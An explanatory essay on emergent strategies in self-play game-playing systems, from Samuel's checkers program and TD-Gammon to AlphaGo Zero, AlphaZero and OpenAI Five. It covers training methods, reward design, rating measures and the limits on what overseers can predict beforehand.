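# Emergent behaviour in self-play systems and what it means for oversight

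## How self-play works, and the gap between the objective and what is learned

In self-play, an AI system learns a game by playing against copies of itself. The designers supply the rules and a way of scoring the result, and some supply no advice on how to play well. Researchers at IBM used the method for checkers in the 1950s and for backgammon around 1990. DeepMind later used the same kind of training for its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, and OpenAI for its Dota 2 team, OpenAI Five, both with far more computing power. Several such programs have learned strategies that their makers neither specified nor expected. This behaviour is usually called "emergent", which for now can mean that nobody scripted it, demonstrated it or specifically rewarded it.

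### Learning from a score

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward, a number that is high when things have gone well. Its policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) gives the standard definition of the best policy as the one with the largest expected sum of rewards, where distant rewards may count for less than immediate ones. That sum, together with any extra rewards the designers add, is the training objective. For chess, it can be as simple as +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

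An objective this simple makes learning harder. A game of backgammon between people usually takes 50 to 60 moves, and if the reward arrives only after the last one, the agent has to work out which earlier moves earned it. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the problem of temporal credit assignment. He contrasts it with supervised learning, where a teacher provides the correct answer for every example. A reward measures how good the outcome was but doesn't show what the agent should have done instead.

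The agent also needs somewhere to store what it learns. A table with one entry per position would be enough for tic-tac-toe, but backgammon has more than 10^20 positions. Most self-play programs since the 1990s have therefore used a neural network, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, squeezes the sum into a fixed range and passes the result on. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a target. Because similar positions give similar sums, what the network learns from one position carries over to others that the agent has never encountered. The resulting strategy was not written by a person, and it is spread across the weights in a form that people can't simply read.

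### A copy as the opponent

An agent that learns from wins and losses needs an opponent it sometimes beats and sometimes loses to. If it wins or loses every game, the results don't show which moves were better. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent and about as strong, so the results stay mixed and each one is informative. The copy improves as the agent does, so a trick stops winning once the copy has learned to counter it. Self-play also needs no human games, because the agent generates its own, as many as the computer can simulate, and can learn from both sides of the board.

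Chess, Go, checkers and backgammon are zero-sum games, meaning that the two players' rewards always add up to zero. This is convenient for self-play because a single estimate of who is winning serves both players, one of whom tries to raise it and the other to lower it. But it also means that an agent's average score against an exact copy of itself stays at zero, however much its play improves. Researchers therefore measure progress by matching the current version against older versions, other programs or people, and turn the results into ratings.

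The best-known rating scale is the one that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula for the higher-rated player is

expected score = 1/(1+10^(-d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(-0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should take some 76 points from a hundred games. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching players in online games, adds a measure of uncertainty to each player's estimated skill. A newcomer's rating can then move fast while a veteran's barely changes. TrueSkill also handles teams and games with more than two sides.

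### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM built the earliest well-known self-play program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how it looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and picked its move assuming that the opponent would always try to minimise the score. The score was a weighted sum of 16 board features, which the program selected from 38 that Samuel had written, plus a separate term for being ahead in pieces.

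For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. After every move, Alpha compared its score for an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one, and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. Beta's weights stayed fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Once Alpha had lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it would not stay stuck with poor weights. Learning was erratic at first. Samuel then revised the procedure, including a change that let Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games under the revised procedure, lost four and drew six. Samuel judged that the program could learn to play a better-than-average game, though after 28 games it still could not win a certain ending with two kings against one.

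Samuel did not let the program alter the piece-advantage term, which he described as one of the instructions that define the task. If the term's sign had been reversed, the same learning procedure would have produced a better and better player of give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Samuel described a subtler danger in a footnote. Alpha adjusted its weights to make earlier scores agree with later ones, and a program could achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes. The fixed piece term ruled this out. So already in 1959, a program could optimise its objective without achieving what its designer wanted, and the designer had to spot the loophole himself.

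### TD-Gammon

Tesauro, also at IBM, went further in removing human judgement. His backgammon program TD-Gammon was a neural network whose output was an estimate of the chances that White or Black would win, either normally or with a "gammon", which counts double. To choose a move, the program scored the position after every legal move and took the best for the side to play. The same network played both sides. After each move it changed its weights w by the following rule, where Y(t) is its estimate at move t:

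w(t+1) - w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) - Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t-k) ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t

The factor α is a small step size, and ∇Y(k) is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate for position k. Suppose the network gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning and, one move later, 55 per cent. The bracket is then -0.05, and the weights shift so that the earlier positions score slightly lower. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At 0 it applies only to the latest position, and at 1 it applies at full strength back to the start of the game. After the last move, the real result replaces the next estimate. The reward enters only at this step, and at every other step the network learns from its own estimates.

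Training began with random weights, so the network's first moves were random and the early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of turns. Tesauro was surprised that it learned much at all. Within a few thousand games, though, it had learned the elementary tactics of hitting exposed enemy checkers, not exposing its own, and building blockades. After 200,000 games, the best network that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert play. The stronger versions that made TD-Gammon famous also received Neurogammon's hand-made board features as inputs, so they used some human knowledge, although their reward still came only from the result of the game. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games, a small sample for a game with dice.

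Backgammon itself partly explains Tesauro's success. The dice push play into varied positions. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, self-play may explore a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much the learning rule mattered by replacing it with a much simpler one. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, played it against slightly altered copies, and moved the weights towards copies that won. This also produced a competitive player, which led them to conclude that Tesauro's algorithm mattered less than the nature of the game and a task that grows harder as the learner improves.

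### The opening moves

TD-Gammon's influence on human play is clearest in the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Players usually choose between two ways to use the 1. They can "slot", moving one checker from the 6-point to the 5-point. The opponent may hit it there, but if it survives, it can become part of a strong blockade. Or they can "split" their two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24-point to the 23-point, which risks little. According to Tesauro, experts had almost always slotted for thirty years. Then in 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon in which the split came out ahead. A few leading players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from competition.

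The analysis was a rollout, in which the program plays the position after each candidate move to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results in points per game. Other experts interpreted the evidence more cautiously than Tesauro, and later programs partly reversed it.

| Opening roll | Tesauro, 1995 | Woolsey, 1995 | Robertie, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | split | about equal | slot |
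| 4-1 | split | split, clearly | split, by a substantial margin |
| 5-1 | split | split, by a little | split, by a little |

The middle column comes from *Opening Rolls* (Woolsey, 1995), a newsgroup answer by one of the world's top players, and the last from *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006). TD-Gammon revived the split rather than inventing it. Robertie points out that the split had been the accepted way to play a 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s, when a new generation of players took up slotting. Some players also kept slotting. *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (Keith, 2006) found the slot in 36 per cent of opening 2-1s in a sample of online games from 1994 to 2004.

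The programs of the early 1990s were bad at playing "back games", the long defensive struggles from deep in the opponent's territory that often follow when a slotted checker is hit. Woolsey saw that their rollouts might therefore undervalue the slot. More trials would not have helped, because a large sample removes the luck of the dice but not the player's own errors. *ROLLOUTS OF OPENING MOVES FROM EXPERT BG(2.1)* (1994), a newsgroup post, relayed results from a different program that had played out each move 27,216 times, and slotting came last there too for all three rolls. Robertie reports that as programs got better at back games, the slot rose in value for every roll, and for 2-1 it overtook the split. The margins were always small. TD-Gammon's figures for 2-1, which Woolsey and Bagai reproduce in *Woolsey-Bagai Match*, favoured the split by 0.018 points per game, while the 2006 rollout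 that Keith prints favours the slot by 0.004.

A position from the final of the 1988 World Cup is a better candidate for real novelty. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and made a play that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have played two of the four moves differently, bringing a pair of rear checkers forward to a point that experts thought inferior. Tesauro reports that in a rollout, again done by TD-Gammon itself, this play gained nearly a tenth of a point, far more than the difference between plays in any of the openings.

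### What an overseer can know beforehand

TD-Gammon's reward did not specify anything about slots, splits or rear checkers. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the general problem when programs like Samuel's were new. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that learning machines escape their makers' complete control, and that people may understand what a machine is doing only long after that understanding could be of use. Samuel replied in the same journal that autumn, insisting that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" and that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

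Samuel was right about where the behaviour comes from. TD-Gammon's preference for the split followed from the rules, the reward, the learning procedure and the dice, all of which people had supplied. But knowing this does little to help an overseer predict the behaviour. People can work out the best play completely for a game as small as tic-tac-toe, but in 1992 nobody could do this for backgammon, so nobody could derive the right opening from the rules. Even a perfect theory of the game would not have been enough to predict TD-Gammon's play, because a trained program also has errors of its own, such as TD-Gammon's poor handling of back games. Experts noticed the new opening quickly, but they needed years and stronger programs to decide whether it was an insight or a by-product of a flaw.

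The objective defines what counts as success but not how the system will achieve it. An overseer needs to work out how much of the system's method anyone can know before training begins, and how to find out the rest.

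## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go from the result of the game alone

Go shows more clearly than backgammon how far a system can get without human advice, because it has no dice and people have studied it for thousands of years. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever occupies or surrounds more of the board at the end wins. White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had started from random moves and become stronger than any earlier Go program.

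The designers gave the program some knowledge of Go, including an exact simulator of the rules and scoring. Its network took the board as a 19-by-19 image, and the training procedure used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. But the designers gave it no example games, no board features like those Tesauro gave the stronger versions of TD-Gammon, and no advice about bad moves. AlphaGo Zero had to learn for itself that a player should usually not fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed holes that keep a group safe from capture, whereas earlier programs had all forbidden this.

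### One position, step by step

The network computes (p, v) = f(s). The input s is the current position and the seven before it. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a forecast of the result for the player to move, from -1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A v of 0.2 therefore means a 60 per cent chance of winning. Suppose only three moves, A, B and C, are worth considering in some position, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

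AlphaGo Zero doesn't play directly from these numbers. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through 1,600 short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same at the next position, until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position. The program then goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count N of every move on it, and updates Q, which is the average of all the evaluations found beyond that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

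U(s,a) = k × P(s,a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

P(s,a) is the network's probability for move a, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. If k = 1.5 and, after 100 simulations, A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 visits and average values of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, their bonuses are about 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27, for totals of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.32. The next simulation tries C, even though C has the lowest average. A move's bonus shrinks as it collects visits, so most simulations eventually go to the moves with the best averages.

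The program turns the final visit counts N into search probabilities π, which are proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is called the temperature. If the counts are 1,200, 300 and 100, the probabilities at τ = 1 are the moves' shares of the visits, 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. Lower temperatures favour the leading move more strongly, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of playing the most-visited move approaches 1. In training, AlphaGo Zero picked the first 30 moves of each game at τ = 1 and the rest with τ close to zero.

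The program plays both sides in this way until both pass, one resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. It then labels every stored position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and -1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z - v)² - π·log p + c||θ||²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third discourages large weights. If the player in the example wins and v was 0.2, the first term is (1 - 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term, using natural logarithms, is -(0.75 log 0.4 + 0.1875 log 0.4 + 0.0625 log 0.2), or about 0.96. The loss is about 1.60 before adding the third term.

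The update moves v up from 0.2 towards 1. It also raises the probability of A from 0.4 towards 0.75 and lowers those of B and C towards 0.1875 and 0.0625. The network had given A and B the same probability, but the search favoured A, and the update moves the network part of the way towards that result. Even if the network's outputs matched their targets exactly, the loss would be about 0.70, because π is spread over three moves. In practice, one position changes the weights very little, because each training step averages over 2,048 positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games. Lucky wins and undeserved losses in z therefore tend to cancel out.

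The search solves much of the credit assignment problem that Tesauro described, because it compares the moves in a position and supplies a target for each. Training on these targets improves the network, which makes the next search stronger and its targets better. The only outside information in this loop is the rules and the final score.

Two other parts of the procedure address old problems of self-play. Every 1,000 training steps, a new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55 per cent. Samuel's checkers program had used a similar test. Tesauro had warned that self-play without dice may explore too few positions. AlphaGo Zero's designers added randomness by varying the opening moves and by mixing random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities at the start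 of every search, so that the search would sometimes examine moves to which the network had given low probabilities.

### Three days and forty days

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with roughly 0.4 seconds of search per move. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and had taken months to train. After 72 hours the two programs played a match under the time limits of the Lee Sedol games, and AlphaGo Zero won 100-0. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

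DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days and 29 million games. This version reached an Elo rating of 5,185 in a tournament at five seconds per move. AlphaGo Master came second at 4,858. Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games and had hand-made features. It had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated only 3,055, so anyone who tested the network alone would have badly underestimated the whole program.

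AlphaGo Zero's 327-point Elo lead over Master corresponds to an expected score of about 87 per cent. In a separate 100-game match, AlphaGo Zero won 89-11. Chance can easily shift such a result by three or four games, so the two figures agree well. But the match gave each player two hours plus overtime, while the ratings came from games at five seconds per move. The agreement therefore suggests that AlphaGo Zero kept its lead at much longer thinking times, but it is not a strict test of the rating formula.

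Ratings from self-play need an outside reference. Silver and colleagues included the results of the human matches in their calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Tian, Ma and colleagues found a related problem when they rebuilt the method at Facebook for *ELF OpenGo* (2019). If each version is rated only against the one before it, the rating goes up whenever the newer version wins, even if it has become worse against older ones. A tournament among all the saved versions showed a drop in skill between training steps 300,000 and 400,000 that did not show up in the simple self-play rating.

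The Facebook project is also the best evidence that DeepMind's result did not depend on an unpublished trick. The team had to choose several settings that DeepMind had left out of its papers, including the search constant k, which worked best at 1.5 among the values they tried. Training on 2,000 graphics processors produced 20 million games and a superhuman player after nine days. An earlier prototype had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals 20-0. The team had changed the prototype's code during training and could not reproduce that model exactly, but the new model won 60 per cent of its games against it. The method now needs much less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a 2019 paper on the open-source program KataGo, estimates that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo.

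DeepMind reported smooth progress, without the oscillations that earlier research had led it to expect, but Facebook's replication did not reproduce this. The strength of Facebook's model varied considerably from one saved version to the next, and smaller training steps did not reduce the variation. At the start, the model also overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too early and the games became less diverse. The training system corrected this by sampling equal numbers of wins for each colour.

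### What the program learned, and when

AlphaGo Zero's games make it possible to date the appearance of familiar Go knowledge during the three-day run.

| Hours of training | What appeared in self-play |
|---|---|
| 3 | greedy attempts to capture stones, much like a human beginner's |
| 10 | a weak corner move, more often than any other corner sequence |
| 19 | the basics of life and death (which groups can escape capture), influence and territory |
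| 47 | the "3-3 invasion", a corner sequence common in professional play, more often than any other |
| 70 | a balanced game with several battles, which White won by half a point |

The entries for 3, 19 and 70 hours each describe a single fast game, so they illustrate the program's progress rather than measure it. The evidence on corner sequences is firmer because Silver and colleagues counted how often each one occurred throughout training. Professionals have worked out these standard sequences, called joseki, over generations. The program found several of them, used them for a while, and later favoured previously unknown variations.

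How often the program played a sequence shows how much it favoured that sequence at the time, but its favourites weren't always good. Ten hours into training, its favourite was a weak move. The later variations deserve more trust because a much stronger player chose them, but a 100-0 match tests the whole program and can't show how much any one corner sequence contributed. Backgammon experts had the same difficulty with TD-Gammon's opening moves.

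The half-point win at 70 hours also fits the objective. Winning by half a point and winning by 50 points both give z = +1, so training does not reward a larger margin. Someone who expects the program to maximise territory, as a rough summary of the rules might suggest, will misread some of its moves as errors.

Even specialists found it hard to predict which stages of the game a program would learn first. Tian and colleagues expected their program to master the endgame first, because a search guided by a random network gets real information only where it can reach the end of the game and count the score. Better play should then have spread backwards towards the opening. In their run, the first 60 moves did lag behind, partly because of early overfitting, but the middle and later stages improved at almost the same rate, so they concluded that the trend was weak.

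### The late ladders

Even more surprisingly, AlphaGo Zero learned the ladder much later than the other basics, well after it had picked up ideas that people find harder. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. At each step the defender has only one move that might escape, and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat. If the chase reaches the edge of the board, the defender loses the stones. If it runs into another of the defender's stones, the group escapes and the attacker is usually left with a badly weakened position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which is mainly about defeating later Go programs, describes the ladder as often the first tactic a beginner learns.

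ELF OpenGo also had trouble with ladders. Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions and tested the network on them throughout training. Its error rate generally fell while the size of the training steps stayed the same, and rose for a time after each reduction. The network still made mistakes late in training, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

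The search is part of the explanation. Even if it is likely to pick each correct move, it is unlikely to pick all of them in a long sequence (Facebook AI, 2019). If it followed the right move nine times out of ten, for example, it would get through a 30-move ladder only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). People don't need to explore this way because they recognise that every step repeats the last and can look straight at where the diagonal ends.

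The network's design may be the other part of the explanation. Each of its layers combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, but the outcome of a ladder can depend on one stone in the opposite corner. Tian and colleagues suspect that such a network memorises particular ladders instead of learning the general rule. They did not train a different kind of network to test this, so it remains a plausible guess.

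ELF OpenGo could manage several battles at once but was weak at reading ladders, which is an easier skill. Someone assessing a human player would not bother to check for this gap, because a person who can manage several battles can certainly read a ladder. The program's results also hid the weakness. When the prototype played professionals, its estimated chance of winning sometimes fell suddenly, a sign of weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not hold on to their advantage and lost every game.

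### Learning from people instead

For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS Go server. This network correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of moves in a separate set of professional games, against 49.0 per cent for the self-play network after three days of training. It also played better at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

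The human-trained network learned to predict what a person would play, and people often play moves that are not the best. AlphaGo Zero's targets came from its own search, which could find better moves than the network alone. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network did, but the table of results shows a lower error for the self-play network, 0.177 against 0.207. If the table is right, the self-play network made better predictions about human games without having trained on any.

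The result shows that similarity to human play is a poor measure of strength. ELF OpenGo's agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46 per cent after less than a tenth of its training, while its playing strength kept rising. An observer who tracked only that agreement would have thought learning had nearly stopped. The result does not prove that human examples are harmful. AlphaGo Master had learned from them and was far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and its loss to AlphaGo Zero can't be attributed to the human games alone because the programs differed in other ways.

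The most famous surprising move in computer Go was played by AlphaGo, rather than AlphaGo Zero, in the second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that move 37 was so unusual that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

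The program that played move 37 predated AlphaGo Zero and had learned from human games before improving through self-play. Google trained its network on 30 million expert moves until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, according to its post *AlphaGo*. Move 37 therefore shows that a system that starts by imitating people can still depart from them. AlphaGo Zero's previously unknown corner sequences show what self-play can find without human games. People can play moves as rare as move 37 too. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

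### AlphaZero: the same method in chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network unusually well, since its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. Chess has pieces that can cross the whole board in one move, pawns that only go forward, and many draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the method depended on Go by removing the parts specific to it. The resulting program, AlphaZero, did not use rotations and reflections, and its v predicted the expected result, counting a draw as 0. It also dropped the 55 per cent test and always generated games with the latest network. Apart from the amount of random noise, the settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, though each game had its own separately trained network.

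AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in less than two. Training this quickly took 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and beat Elmo with 90 wins and eight losses. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and used its network to choose which ones to examine.

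In a larger test in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest (The Next Web, 2018).

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess but no opening theory, yet it found all 12 of the most popular human openings and played each of them frequently during training. These openings must therefore owe much of their popularity to the game itself and not only to human habit. Researchers have since extended this comparison with human knowledge by probing the network for chess concepts.

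## OpenAI Five: team play in Dota 2 under a hand-built reward

In AlphaZero's games, players take turns and see the whole board, so the program could search ahead before every move. In the video game Dota 2, ten players act at once and fog hides much of the map. OpenAI Five, the self-play system that beat the game's world champions in April 2019, chose its actions without any search. Its designers also rewarded it for about twenty intermediate results, such as earning gold and destroying towers, whereas AlphaZero learned only from the final result of each game. These added rewards make OpenAI Five's play harder to interpret, because a tactic may come from self-play, from the rewards or from both.

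Dota 2 has two teams of five, with bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps march down the lanes throughout the game. Heroes earn gold and experience, largely by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and use them to buy items and improve their abilities. A hero that dies returns after a delay. The game ends when one team destroys the other's ancient, a building inside its base. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, and has to guess what the enemy is doing elsewhere.

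### Five copies of one network

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions per hero, compared with some 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network chose from between 8,000 and 80,000 actions at an average step, depending on the hero. Its input was about 16,000 numbers, rather than the screen image, giving the health, position and other properties of everything its team could see. The network received all of this information at every step, while a human player would have to click through the map and menus to find it. Its average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was close to a person's.

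The network had about 159 million weights, most of them in an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. This memory helps when an enemy has walked out of sight. Each of the five heroes had its own copy of the network. The copies shared weights and received nearly the same observations, but each had a separate memory and an extra input that identified its hero.

OpenAI (2018) stressed in its June announcement that the copies had no explicit communication channel. Irpan (2018), an outside researcher, was impressed at first but concluded that their cooperation was not very surprising given how much each copy could observe. Every copy saw its teammates' positions, health and remaining magical energy at all times, so it could work out what they had just done. The final network also pooled a quarter of the processed observations across all five copies. Human teams coordinate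 with much less information about one another.

### Learning in small steps

OpenAI Five learned from rewards alone, using a policy-gradient method. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had no search to supply training targets. As the copies play, the network also estimates how much reward should follow from each situation. The "advantage" of an action is how much more reward it leads to than the estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and those with a negative advantage less likely.

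A single batch of games contains a lot of luck, so large changes are risky. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, limits them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define r as an action's new probability divided by its old one and A as its estimated advantage. Training then maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1-ε, 1+ε) × A)

where "clip" means that any r outside the range from 1-ε to 1+ε counts as the nearest end of the range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2. If an action had a probability of 10 per cent and turned out well, the objective rewards raising it to 12 per cent but no further. If it turned out badly, there is nothing to gain from going below 8 per cent. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored this method at 0.82, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Without the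 limit, the score fell to -0.39. PPO was not specific to games, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes it as the method to improve on.

PPO does not remove the credit assignment problem, which is severe in Dota 2. OpenAI Five's objective discounted delayed rewards according to a horizon, the delay after which a reward counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. In most of OpenAI's small experiments, the horizon was 180 seconds. At the start of a game, a win 45 minutes away would be 15 such horizons in the future and count for less than a millionth of its full value. During the main training run, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from one minute to 14. Even at 14 minutes, the win would count for only about 4 per cent of its value, so the agent had to learn the early game mostly from nearer rewards.

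### Ten months of training and the match against OG

The main run began on 30 June 2018 and took ten months, including 180 days of actual training. By the match against the champions, it had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. This figure covers only the machines that adjusted the weights, which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the cost. Most of the remaining cost came from running the games and choosing the actions. According to OpenAI (2019), the system had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota 2. It played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

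The main matches against strong human teams were as follows.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | five strong players, four with professional experience | 2-1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1-2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, at the world championship | 0-2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3-0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4-0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3-0 |
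| April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2-0 |

The games against OG lasted 38 and 21 minutes. Winning both is weak evidence that the system was the better team, since a team wins both games against an equal opponent a quarter of the time. OG was also no longer the strongest team in the world; Irpan (2019) found it ranked about eleventh at the time. The system's longer record is stronger evidence. From October 2018 it won 12 games in a row against professional teams, which would happen about once in 4,096 attempts if the sides were equal.

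But these teams had little chance to study OpenAI Five. Irpan quotes the OG player N0tail, who was sure that his team would win at least one game in five and expected to win very reliably if it could play 50. The record therefore shows that OpenAI Five could beat professionals who had barely played it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI opened the system to the public to test it against many more opponents.

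### The reward table and the scripts

Members of the OpenAI team who knew the game chose the rewards at the start of the project and later made only small adjustments. These are the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Reducing the enemy ancient from full health to none | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
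| Destroying a tower, depending on its position | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | the hero that gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | the hero that gains it |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | the hero that recovers |
| Killing an enemy hero | -0.6 | the hero that kills |
| Dying | -1 | the hero that dies |

Killing an enemy earns a positive reward overall, because the gold and experience it brings add more than the negative entry for the kill subtracts. Someone who read only that entry might expect the system to avoid killing. Even a hand-written reward can be hard to interpret, because the effect of one entry depends on the others.

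The designers then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which made the game zero-sum. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018) explains that this stopped the teams from finding situations that rewarded both sides, and that it also rewarded a team for saving a tower. Because heroes grow far more powerful as the game goes on, the designers also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, 100 gold was worth 0.13 instead of 0.6. At the start of the game, a hero with no share in its teammates' rewards would gain as much from 833 gold as from a win.

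Hand-written scripts made some of the decisions. They bought items and improved abilities in a fixed order for each hero, chose which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes. During training, the designers varied the purchases at random, partly by adding items that people often buy for that hero. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the only use of data from human games.

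The system also played a reduced game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes. The system's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but didn't improve fast enough to be ready for the match against OG. Irpan regretted the small pool because the learned strategies might not carry over to the full game, which limits what human players can learn from them.

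### Team spirit

A reward for each hero's own results helps the network learn which action paid off, but it can also encourage heroes to compete with their teammates for gold. The designers controlled this trade-off with a number τ between 0 and 1, which they called team spirit. If ρ_i is the reward that hero i earns by itself, the reward it receives is

r_i = (1-τ)ρ_i + τ·mean(ρ)

where the mean covers all five heroes. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, so that the mean is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. At τ = 1, each of the five receives 0.2. The total is 1 in both cases, and τ only changes how the team divides it.

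The division of reward affects which actions training encourages. Suppose a hero loses 1 in reward by dying so that a teammate gains 2. The mean is again 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the hero that dies receives -0.64, so training discourages the sacrifice. Training encourages it once τ exceeds about 0.83, and at τ = 1 the hero receives 0.2.

OpenAI Five started with τ at 0.3 and ended with it at 1. In a small experiment on early training, Berner and colleagues found that selfish heroes learned fastest until they reached the level of a weak player, after which a τ of 0.5 did best. They expected a τ of 1 to do best later, because it matches the aim of winning as a team, but the experiment was too short to test this.

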